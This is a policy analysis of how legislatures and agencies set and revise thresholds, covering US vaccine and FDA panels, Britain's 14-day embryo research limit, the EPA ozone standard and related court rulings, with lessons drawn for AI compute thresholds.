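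California also rewrote its laws in September 2025. The laws had followed federal recommendations as they changed. They now use the recommendations of 1 January 2025 as a baseline, which the state's health department can change. This keeps the list from becoming outdated but leaves state officials in control of it.

State rules don't reach roughly two-thirds of workers with employer insurance, because their employers fund their plans directly and federal law prevents states from regulating such plans. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, partly filled the gap by promising that its members would cover, until the end of 2026, every vaccine recommended as of 1 September 2025. The promise was useful to patients, but it was voluntary, and patients had no vote on whether insurers would renew it.

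### Conflicts of interest and public trust

Kennedy defended dismissing the committee mainly by arguing that conflicts of interest had made it a rubber stamp for vaccines and that only removing every member could restore public confidence. His department added an argument about democratic control, saying that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members and that, without dismissals, Trump could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

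The complaint about conflicts of interest had some basis in the CDC's past. In 2009 the health department's inspector general examined the CDC's advisory committees and found omissions in 97 percent of members' disclosure forms. Many were clerical, but the inspector also found that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64 percent of members. But Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in 2025 that the share of vaccine committee members reporting a conflict had fallen from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Members with a conflict also had to abstain from related votes. If some had broken the rules, Kennedy could have dismissed them individually. Some of his own first appointees had worked as expert witnesses in lawsuits against a vaccine manufacturer.

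The democratic argument is better, because voters had chosen a new president and the committee's work has large public consequences. But staggered terms exist to stop one election from replacing a whole panel. The administration could also have rejected the old committee's recommendations through the CDC's director, but it would have had to explain in public why it disagreed with 17 specialists.

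The polls do not suggest that the clean sweep restored confidence. KFF, a health research organisation, asks Americans whether they trust the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines:

| Date of poll | Share who trust the CDC on vaccines |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 63% |
| July 2025 | 57% |
| September 2025 | 50% |
| January 2026 | 47% |

Kennedy was right that trust had fallen before he took office, since it was much higher early in the pandemic. It fell further afterward, mostly among Democrats, and did not recover comparably among Republicans. The survey question was about the CDC, not the committee, and the director's dismissal and Kennedy's own statements probably affected the answers too. Still, if the new committee had won over people who distrusted the old one, there should have been some sign of it in the answers by January.

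### Advice that the Food and Drug Administration can reject

By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine, asks expert panels to vote on particular products or safety questions, but no law requires it to follow the result. FDA officials sign the decision and have to defend it.

Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross studied 376 FDA panel meetings on drugs and medical devices that held votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the panel's recommendation in 22 percent of its decisions, and in three-quarters of those it was stricter than the panel. It departed more often when members were divided, as one would hope if officials treat the vote as evidence.

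Joshua Daval and colleagues examined only panel votes on drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA's action matched 88 percent of them. The agency approved 97 percent of the new drugs that panels supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. The FDA looks less strict here than in the earlier study, but the two studies cover different products and periods. The result also depends partly on when researchers stop counting, because a drug that the FDA first turns down may win approval later with better data.

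High agreement doesn't prove that the panels have much influence, because officials may often have reached the same view on their own. The FDA also decides when to convene a panel, so it can easily avoid an unwelcome vote. Daval's team found that the agency held 50 drug panel meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

When the FDA asks a panel for advice and then rejects it, the disagreement is public. In November 2020 a panel considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten members voted that the main trial was not adequate evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain and none voted in favour. The FDA approved it seven months later, three members resigned in protest, and two congressional committees investigated. The FDA had overruled its advisers, but it could not claim their support. A secretary who replaces a panel can obtain a favourable vote and present the decision as the panel's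 advice.

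## Britain's fourteen-day limit on embryo research

Scientists in the UK may not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament wrote that limit into an act in 1990, so only another act can extend it, and none has. No British minister has the kind of power over it that an American health secretary has over what insurers must cover, which the secretary can change by replacing the members of a panel. The limit supports the case for fixing a threshold in statute, although for its first 26 years nobody had much reason to want it moved.

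### Why fourteen days

In 1978 a woman in England gave birth to the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The birth caused pride and unease, and in 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. Its members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

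The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) recommended allowing embryo research under licence until the fourteenth day after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form, appears at about that time. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, so it is hard to think of it as one individual. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain.

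The committee made a value judgment when it chose 14 days, as anyone who sets a threshold does, and it was unusually open about this. It accepted that development is continuous and that no single stage matters more than the others, but it wanted a precise limit, partly to calm public anxiety. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, while the British Medical Association preferred 14. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos.

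### What Parliament kept for itself

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. The government's own bill in 1990 offered MPs a choice between a ban and research within limits (Nuffield Council on Bioethics). Party leaders let MPs vote by conscience, and MPs chose to allow research by 364 to 193. Warnock later thought the six years between her report and the act had helped, because the public had time to get used to the idea (Progress Educational Trust, *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*).

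Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, no licence can authorise keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and the law assumes this has happened by the end of 14 days. Keeping one longer is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Within that limit, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) decides which research may go ahead. It must be satisfied that a project needs human embryos and serves a purpose listed in the law.

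The Health Secretary appoints the HFEA's members, but the chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and professionals in the field must be a minority of the members. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) list nine lay members and five professionals. Four of the 14 declared an interest in the fertility business.

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Allow research beyond 14 days | Parliament, by a new act |
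| Ban more uses of embryos | Ministers, by regulation |
| Add a purpose for research | Ministers, by regulation, if both Houses vote for it |
| Approve a particular project | The HFEA |

Ministers can therefore make the rules stricter fairly quickly, but they cannot relax the time limit. This protects what the public was promised without an independent board. Parliament did widen the permitted purposes of embryo research in 2001, when it allowed research aimed at treating serious diseases with stem cells.

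### Twenty-six years without a conflict

When Parliament set the limit, scientists could keep embryos alive for only about a week, so for most of its history the limit was a "truly academic issue" (Greely, 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). British laboratories had no reason to complain about it, unlike American banks, which complained about their $50 billion threshold until Congress raised it.

Politicians nevertheless treated the limit's survival as proof of its strength. During a later debate on fertility treatment, the health minister Jane Ellison said it had "stood the test of time" and that there was no slippery slope (Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*). That claims too much, because the limit had not yet stopped anyone. The limit probably did help scientists, though, by making research in the first two weeks acceptable to people who feared where it might lead. It is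 also easier to agree on a limit before anyone's money or career depends on exceeding it.

The 14-day limit was tested in May 2016, when two teams, led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York, reported that they had kept human embryos developing for 12 to 13 days. They had given the embryos a nutrient mixture and a surface to attach to in place of the womb. To the researchers' surprise, the embryos kept organising themselves without maternal tissue. Both teams ended their experiments because of the 14-day rule. No American federal law required the New York team to stop, but scientists there follow the limit as an international convention, according to the Baker Institute (2022).

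The limit now restricts research on the third and fourth weeks of development, when the heart and the beginnings of the brain and spinal cord form and many pregnancies fail. Researchers know little about this period. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for a longer limit, argues that the rule also discourages work on earlier stages, because researchers struggle to get permission and funding for projects that come close to day 14.

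### When the definition goes out of date

The act's definition of an embryo caused trouble long before the fourteen-day limit did. In 1990 Parliament defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Six years later, scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an empty egg. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that a human embryo made in this way would fall outside the act. Less than three weeks later, Parliament banned placing one in a woman. Higher courts later decided that the act had covered cloned embryos after all, and in 2008 Parliament rewrote the definition.

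Stem cells have since raised the same problem. Scientists can grow them into structures that resemble early embryos without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described a model similar to a 14-day-old human embryo. The HFEA considers such models to be outside the act, so researchers may grow them for more than 14 days, which would be a crime with an embryo. A voluntary British code of practice has covered the models since July 2024. Counting days would not work well for them in any case, because a model can skip some of the early stages.

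The Nuffield Council on Bioethics opposes treating embryo models as embryos in law. A similar legal interpretation in Australia has effectively halted research on them there. The council would prefer Parliament to give the models a separate legal status, ban anyone from implanting them in a woman or an animal, and let regulators test further rules on a small scale.

### The route used for mitochondrial donation

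Parliament has relaxed one strict rule on embryos without rewriting the whole act or handing the decision to experts. The rule concerned mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe or fatal disease. Doctors can largely prevent mothers from passing on these faults by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria.

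The law prohibits using genetically altered eggs or embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2008 Parliament added a clause that let ministers make an exception by regulation, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease and only if both Houses voted for it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | Parliament passes the enabling clause |
| April 2011 | An expert panel convened by the HFEA publishes its first review of safety and effectiveness |
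| June 2012 | The Nuffield Council concludes that the treatment would be ethical if it proves safe enough |
| September to December 2012 | The HFEA consults the public |
| March 2013 and June 2014 | The panel publishes two more reviews |
| February to May 2014 | The government consults on draft regulations |
| 3 February 2015 | The Commons approves the regulations by 382 votes to 128 |
| 24 February 2015 | The Lords approves them by 280 to 48 |
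| December 2016 | After a fourth review, the HFEA agrees to accept applications |
| March 2017 | The HFEA licenses a clinic in Newcastle |
| February 2018 | The HFEA's first approvals, for two patients, become public |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team reports eight births |

More than six years passed between the enabling clause and the votes, and three more before the public heard of the first approved patients. The HFEA has to approve each patient as well as the clinic. By July 2025, 22 women had begun treatment and seven had given birth, one of them to twins. None of the eight babies showed signs of mitochondrial disease, though some had low levels of the faulty DNA.

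Parliament caused little of the delay. The government presented the final regulations in December 2014, and both Houses approved them within ten weeks. That is less than the three months the European Parliament and the Council have to object to a delegated act. Establishing whether the treatment was safe enough took most of the remaining time.

This procedure let elected politicians decide twice. In 2008 they chose the only purpose that could justify an exception, and in 2015 they voted again, knowing what the treatment involved and what experts thought of the risks. The American law on preventive care does not provide for a second vote. Britain's second vote was limited, however, because MPs debated for only 90 minutes and could not amend the regulations.

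### From fourteen days to thirty

The HFEA would like a similar clause for the 14-day limit. Its *Modernising fertility law* (2023) explains that Parliament must reopen the whole act to change the limit, and seldom has time to do so. The report suggests changing it through regulations that both Houses would have to approve, with regular HFEA updates to a parliamentary committee, so that the regulator isn't seen as "writing its own rules". The HFEA also wants the act to keep a clear time limit.

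In November 2024 the HFEA's board recommended extending the limit to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Greely gives a practical reason for a limit of around four or five weeks. Scientists can rarely obtain younger embryos from miscarriages or abortions, so they have few other ways to study development before that point.

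Some opponents object to how the limit would be changed. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *A briefing on the Human Fertilisation Embryology Authority (HFEA) consultation* warned that "future-proofing" the act could let ministers abolish the time limit by regulation. The risk is real because Parliament almost never rejects regulations; when MPs voted on mitochondrial donation, the Commons had not rejected any since 1979. Parliament could reduce the risk by writing a maximum time limit into the enabling clause, as it restricted the clause for mitochondrial donation to a single purpose.

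Others object to the extension itself. The Bishop of Chelmsford told the House of Lords in June 2026 that an embryo's individual identity matters to its moral status, so research should not go past 14 days. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, pointed out that the scientists promising medical benefits have the most to gain, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. She suspects the limit was never a moral constraint, since calls to extend it came as soon as it began to restrict anyone (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*).

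Her suspicion is hard to dismiss. The facts about twinning and the primitive streak have not changed since 1984, but scientists could now learn more by studying embryos beyond fourteen days. That is a reasonable ground for reopening a compromise, but it weakens any assurance that the next limit will be final.

The public seems to care more about having a firm limit than about exactly where it falls. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes a dialogue with more than 200 people, about 100 of whom met for six sessions in February and March 2026. The organisers didn't ask them to vote on a policy. Most participants wanted a fixed limit in law but disagreed about where to set it, and they insisted that research stop before an embryo could feel pain. Their preference for a fixed limit conflicts with the International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines, which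 replaced the 14-day limit with case-by-case review.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed combining the two approaches. Parliament would set a maximum of 30 days, long enough to study the closing of the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a limit for their own project, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. The HFEA could set this limit anywhere up to Parliament's maximum.

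Parliament has yet to vote on whether to change the 14-day limit, ten years after scientists reached it, and the government has no immediate plans for reform. Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asking for a power to extend the limit by regulation. The minister replied that the legislative programme was too full for reform in that session. In its briefing for the same debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA asked for stronger powers over clinics and online services but did not mention the 14-day limit.

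### A limit that keeps its meaning

A 14-day-old embryo is no more developed in 2026 than it was in 1984, so Parliament's limit still marks the same stage. The AI capability that a compute threshold marks changes as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall nearly a thousandfold in the time between the enabling clause for mitochondrial donation and the votes, and about 59,000-fold over the ten years since scientists first approached the embryo limit. AI companies had also passed the European threshold before the rules applied, so lawmakers there never had a period in which the threshold was in force but affected no one.

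The votes themselves would be less of an obstacle. The compute needed would fall by about 19 percent in ten weeks, so a legislature could insist on approving each new threshold if experts had the evidence ready beforehand. It could also copy the one-way power in the 1990 act, letting a regulator lower a compute threshold alone but requiring a vote to raise it. The regulator could then respond quickly to efficient models, while a government that wanted to spare its national companies would have to win the argument in public. But the regulator would need the legislature's approval to stop covering models that had turned out to be harmless, so its workload would keep growing between votes.

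## The ozone standard and what American courts let an agency decide

Unlike Britain's Parliament, which kept the power to set the time limit for embryo research, the US Congress has never chosen a national limit for ozone in the air. In the Clean Air Act, it stated the goal in one sentence and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to pick the number. When the EPA tightened the limit in 1997, truckers, other businesses and three states argued that Congress had given away a power only Congress may use. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2001, and its decision is still the best guide to how far Congress could let an agency set AI thresholds. The Court has since required Congress to grant powers more clearly and has given the president more control over the people who use them.

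### How much ozone is too much

Ground-level ozone forms when sunlight acts on exhaust fumes and other pollutants. It inflames the lungs and sets off asthma attacks. According to the Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), the EPA must set a limit that is "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". But ozone has no known safe level, and the harm increases gradually with the concentration.

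The 1979 ozone limit was 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. In July 1997 the EPA replaced it with 0.08, averaged over eight hours. An eight-hour limit of 0.09 would have kept roughly the old level of protection, so the agency had effectively tightened the limit by about 0.01 parts per million.

The EPA had also considered 0.07 but rejected it because the effects at such low levels were less certain and mostly temporary, and because ozone from natural sources sometimes came close to that level. None of the agency's scientific advisers had favoured going below 0.08. But they had told the EPA that no "bright line" separated the options, which made the choice a matter of policy.

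In May 1999 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the EPA by two votes to one (EPA, 1999). In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A* (1999), the court accepted that the agency had considered reasonable factors, such as how severe the effects were and how many people they touched. But the judges could find no principle, in the Act or in the EPA's explanation, for turning those factors into a number. Evidence is always thinner at lower concentrations, so the argument against 0.07 would have worked just as well against 0.08. The judges compared the Act to an order to select "big guys", and the EPA to an agency that says it will consider height and weight but doesn't specify how tall or heavy someone must be. They told the EPA to find a principle of its own or ask Congress for one.

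An agency that set a compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP would face the same complaint. It could argue that larger models are more dangerous and that the evidence about smaller ones is weaker, but it could use the same arguments to defend 10^25 or 10^27.

### An intelligible principle

All nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to reverse the lower court on this point. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to anyone else. Since 1928, however, the Court has let agencies make rules if Congress gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor weaker than necessary, and found this guidance sufficient. The Court had never required Congress to say exactly how much harm is too much. In 1991, for example, it had let the Attorney General temporarily ban a drug to avoid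 "an imminent hazard to the public safety", without requiring Congress to specify how imminent the hazard had to be.

Only two statutes had failed the test, both in 1935. One gave no guidance, and the other allowed regulation of the whole economy in the name of "fair competition". The Court had accepted even loose instructions, such as to act in the "public interest". The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act* says the doctrine was "moribund" before the lower court revived it.

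The justices agreed less about the reasoning. John Paul Stevens and David Souter thought the Court should admit that the EPA was exercising legislative power and still uphold the Act. Clarence Thomas doubted that an intelligible principle was always enough to make a delegation constitutional.

Scalia also wrote that the guidance Congress must give depends on how much power it grants. Congress need not tell the EPA how to define "country elevator" (a grain store), but it must give "substantial guidance" on air standards that affect the whole economy. Congress could probably give little guidance on a compute threshold that only makes companies file a report, but it would have to give much more on one that stops them from training a model.

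The Supreme Court also rejected the lower court's remedy, which was to let the agency limit its own power. If Congress grants an agency too much power, the agency can't fix the law by limiting itself, because choosing the limits would also be an exercise of that power. An AI regulator could publish a careful method for setting its threshold, which would help the public hold it to account, but if the statute gave no guidance, the method wouldn't make it constitutional.

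Industry also wanted the EPA to consider costs, arguing that an expensive standard can damage health by putting people out of work. Scalia accepted that it can, but Congress had mentioned costs explicitly elsewhere in the Act, and he didn't believe it had granted such an important power through the words "adequate margin". If no level of ozone is safe and costs don't count, the standard should logically be close to zero, which would close much of the economy. The EPA therefore has to choose a higher level without citing cost, which is probably one of its main reasons. Congress should say openly whether an AI regulator may weigh the cost to developers, because otherwise cost may influence the threshold without appearing in the regulator's explanation.

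The EPA did lose on one issue. In 1990 Congress had put a table in the Act that sorted polluted areas by ozone level and gave each group a cleanup deadline. The agency argued that the table didn't govern its new standard, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, although the table fitted the new standard badly. The table used one-hour averages, and some of its deadlines would have passed before anyone could classify an area under the new eight-hour limit. The justices left the EPA to find a reasonable way of combining the table with the new standard. Legislators who let a regulator change an AI threshold, or the measure behind it, should check which other parts of the law rely on the old one.

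The D.C. Circuit upheld the 0.08 figure itself in 2002. In 2004, seven years after adopting the standard, the EPA decided which areas failed to meet it.

### Reviews, scientists and lawsuits

Congress controls the agency through procedure as well as through the wording of the goal. The EPA must review each air standard every five years and revise it where appropriate. A committee of seven outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, recommends changes. It must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air agency. The EPA then publishes a proposal and takes public comments. If the proposal departs from the committee's advice in any important way, the agency must explain why in writing.

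Opponents of the final standard can sue, and judges ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave adequate reasons. Caputo (2025) observes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that courts can check this even when they can't tell whether the decision was correct.

The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline. These are its decisions on ozone:

| Decision | Health standard, parts per million | Years since the previous decision |
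|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 0.12 over one hour | 8 |
| 1993 | No change | 14 |
| 1997 | 0.08 over eight hours | 4 |
| 2008 | 0.075 over eight hours | 11 |
| 2015 | 0.070 over eight hours | 7½ |
| 2020 | No change | Just over 5 |

Congress added the five-year review duty in 1977. Only one of the five later ozone reviews took less than five years, though the last was only a few months late. The EPA was slower with lead, leaving its 1978 limit in place for 30 years before cutting it by 90% in 2008, after a court had ordered a review. The deadline was still useful because citizens could sue when the EPA missed it, and many reviews began or finished only after they did. The EU's compute threshold has no review date, so nobody can sue over it as easily.

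The duty to answer the committee has also had some effect. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit sent back a limit on fine particles because the EPA hadn't properly explained why a weaker limit than the committee wanted would protect the public. But in 2013 the same court upheld an ozone limit that was weaker than the committee's advice. The scientists had unanimously recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 in 2008, and the EPA's administrator, Stephen Johnson, chose 0.075. The court reasoned that the EPA must answer a scientific finding with scientific reasons, but that the size of an adequate safety margin is a policy judgment, which Congress left to the administrator. The committee hadn't made clear whether its recommendation was a scientific finding or a policy judgment.

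This division of work would suit an AI threshold. Experts would have to separate what they know about a model's dangers from how much danger they would personally accept, and any official who overruled them would have to do so publicly. The EU's scientific panel has no comparable right to an answer when it comments on the compute threshold.

Elected politicians can also intervene. In September 2011 President Obama told the EPA to drop a plan to tighten the ozone limit before the next scheduled review. He cited the need to reduce burdens on a recovering economy. The agency itself could not have used that reason, but voters at least knew who had made the decision.

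The committee's main weakness is that the administrator appoints it. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving, and courts rejected the policy in 2020. In 2018 it disbanded a larger group of specialists that was helping the committee review fine particles. President Biden's administrator dismissed all seven committee members in 2021, and the Trump administration dismissed all their successors in January 2025, about four months before Kennedy dismissed the entire vaccine committee. The EPA still has a legal duty to answer its scientists, but that duty constrains the agency less if each new administration chooses scientists it expects to agree with.

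### How clearly Congress must speak

In *Whitman*, the EPA was doing what Congress had plainly told it to do. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it had relied on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal towards gas and renewable energy, and six justices ruled that it lacked the authority. They applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency that asserts an extraordinary power "must point to clear congressional authorization", as Justice Neil Gorsuch repeated in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

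The doctrine makes it risky to regulate AI under old laws. Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law mainly about military supplies, to require reports from developers of models above its compute threshold. That requirement might have been modest enough to survive a court challenge, but an agency that used the same law to stop a company from training a model would probably lose, however sensible its threshold.

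The Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, but Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, but they don't choose the definition themselves.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses electric motors to illustrate the difference. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower wasn't small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. The department would find its definition harder to defend today, because Congress had told it to set efficiency standards for small motors but had not expressly told it to define them.

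An AI law could easily repeat this mistake. California's SB 1047 at one stage covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If Congress passed the same test without saying who should convert it into a figure each year, a regulator could help developers by publishing one, but any of them could argue that the regulator had no authority to do so. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent in Loper Bright that courts would "play a commanding role" in deciding the rules for AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that she probably overstated the danger, since Congress can avoid much of it by stating the agency's authority clearly.

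Congress does not have to put a number in the statute either. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets a charge on telecommunications companies that pays for services in rural areas, schools and libraries. A campaign group, Consumers' Research, argued that because the charge works like a tax, Congress had to fix the rate or at least cap the total. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3 in June 2025. Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, but can do both without a number. A numerical cap could be set too high to limit the agency at all.

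Congress could therefore let an agency choose an AI threshold from scratch, as long as the statute described the purpose and the limits. An instruction to cover models that would substantially help a non-expert build a biological weapon would be much safer in court than one to keep the threshold up to date.

Gorsuch, Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented and want a stricter test. In a 2019 dissent, Gorsuch wrote that Congress must make the policy decisions and leave agencies only to fill in the details. If a majority adopted this view, a law would probably have to say whether the threshold should follow the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger. The agency would then only assess the evidence and do the arithmetic. Specifying this in the law would be better drafting even under the present test.

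### A board the president can dismiss

The president can dismiss the EPA's administrator at any time, so the ozone standard has never had the protection from politics that Britain gave interest rates. In other fields Congress chose commissions whose members the president could remove only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026 in another case about the FTC.

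President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that making binding rules, enforcing them and suing companies are all executive work, and that the president must be free to remove the people who lead it. Otherwise, he argued, voters wouldn't know "whom to blame" when officials use their power badly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that some decisions should depend on judgment and expertise, not only on who is in office.

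The majority left the Federal Reserve out of its ruling, and on the same day the Court decided Trump v. Cook by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the justices upheld the governors' protection against removal without cause, and let Cook stay while her case continued because Trump had not given her notice and a chance to answer. They relied on the history of the country's first two national banks, which the Fed resembles and which also operated without full presidential control.

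The Fed is so far the only exception, and the majority's historical account explains it better than any general principle does. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. Most of the case for protecting interest rates from electoral pressure also applies to safety thresholds. But the Court asked whether an agency has a predecessor from the country's early years, which an AI regulator does not.

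The president could therefore almost certainly dismiss members of a federal board with the power to set a binding AI threshold over an unwelcome vote. In this field, Congress can no longer create the kind of body Majone argued for, whose members have secure terms. The Court left open what happens to lower-ranking officers, such as the preventive-care experts in the Braidwood case.

Congress can still use some weaker protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions Senate confirmation, quorum requirements, and supermajority votes. If a five-member board had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to change a threshold, at least one member from the other party would have to agree. The president could dismiss both members from the other party, but the remaining three couldn't then change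 the threshold.

That would stop a president from raising the threshold to please an AI company, but it could also stop the board from lowering it as training becomes more efficient. Congress could borrow the one-way rule from Britain's embryo law and require four votes to raise the threshold but only three to lower it.

Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work. Congress could probably give secure terms to the members of a panel that studied AI models and recommended a threshold to Congress, provided the panel made no binding rules. Some independent expertise would remain if the agency that made the rules had to respond to the panel in writing, as the EPA must respond to its scientific advisers.

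Gorsuch agreed with the result but pointed out that Congress had given commissions wide powers partly because it expected them to be independent, and that the president now controls those powers. Congress can grant a power by a simple majority, but it may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back if the president vetoes the bill. Congress should assume that any authority it gives a federal AI board will also belong to every future president.

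### How long it takes to change a rule

In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 significant rules and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete, with the slowest taking nearly 14. In 2012, it found that workplace-safety standards took an average of seven years and nine months.

In the early 1990s the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that rule-making was becoming "ossified" because agencies had to prepare so much analysis to satisfy courts and the White House. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this in 2010 using federal rules from 1983 to 2006, and concluded that procedure didn't usually prevent agencies from acting in reasonable time. Two years later they studied the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990 and again found only weak evidence of ossification. Another legal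 scholar, Richard Pierce, objected that most of the department's rules were routine, and that procedure mainly slows the few rules that are important and controversial.

The Yackees described ordinary rules and Pierce described contested ones, so both can be right. The first AI threshold an agency wrote would attract wealthy opponents and probably a lawsuit, so Pierce's account is the better guide to it. Later updates could go faster. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, revises its payment rates for doctors every year. It usually publishes a proposal in July and a final rule in November, and the new rates start in January. Billions of dollars depend on the result, but the timetable is fixed and the method is well known.

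The next table shows how far the compute needed for a given capability would fall during such procedures if training efficiency tripled each year.

| Procedure | Time | Compute still needed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a temporary drug ban | 30 days | 91% |
| Medicare's yearly payment rule, from proposal to effect | About 6 months | 58% |
| GAO's 16 rules, average | About 4 years | 1.2% |
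| Clean Air Act review, if on time | 5 years | 0.4% |
| Workplace-safety standards, average | 7¾ years | 0.02% |

A useful model is the temporary drug ban that the Supreme Court upheld in 1991, which expires after two years, or three with an extension, unless the government completes the normal procedure. Congress could let an AI regulator lower a compute threshold in the same way, so that a sudden gain in efficiency didn't leave dangerous models outside the law for years. Companies would get their full hearing afterwards, and a mistaken change would expire without anyone having to repeal it.

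Agencies already skip the proposal stage often. The GAO found that they did so for about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010, usually by claiming "good cause". A court can cancel a rule if it finds the cause wasn't good enough, so a regulator that expects to make frequent changes needs a firmer legal basis for acting quickly. Congress can provide one by writing a shorter comment period, a deadline or an exemption from White House review into the statute.

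*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a way to change what a law covers without revising a numerical threshold. The EPA keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and any chemical not on the list counts as new and faces extra checks. An AI law could similarly cover models whose abilities are still unfamiliar and stop covering them once the regulator understood them. This would suit a law about unknown dangers but not one about known dangers, because a well-understood model can still help someone build a weapon.

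Caputo suggests that AI systems could do some of the technical work of setting thresholds, while an accountable person would decide whether to accept the result. That could shorten the research, which took much of the time in the ozone reviews, but it would not shorten comment periods or lawsuits.

### Cancelling a rule in Congress

The European Parliament can stop a delegated act on its own. Congress once gave itself similar powers, putting nearly 300 "legislative vetoes" into laws over about 50 years. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional, because Congress can change the law only by passing a bill and sending it to the president.

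The Congressional Review Act of 1996 complies with that ruling. Agencies must send their new rules to Congress, which then has roughly 60 working days to cancel one by resolution, using a faster procedure than usual. The resolution needs only a simple majority in each house, and a minority in the Senate can't block the vote by prolonging debate. But the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Presidents rarely want to cancel their own administration's rules, so the act matters mostly in the months after the White House changes party.

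| Period | Rules cancelled |
|---|---|
| 1996 to 2000 | 0 |
| 2001 to 2008 | 1 |
| 2009 to 2016 | 0 |
| 2017 to 2020 | 16 |
| 2021 to 2024 | 3 |
| 2025 | 22 |

The figure for 2025 includes three federal waivers that had let California set stricter limits on vehicle emissions, although the GAO had advised that the waivers weren't rules under the act. Even that year's total is tiny compared with the three or four thousand rules that agencies issue annually, so for most rules the practical check is a lawsuit.

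An AI threshold adopted late in a presidency would be more exposed to cancellation than most rules, because companies would know which rule they wanted cancelled. The effect could also last, because once Congress has cancelled a rule, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form without a new law. Courts have said little about how that phrase applies to a numerical threshold. If Congress cancelled a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a company could argue that 3 × 10^25 was substantially the same. A regulator required to keep the threshold current might then be unable to use the figures that the evidence supported.

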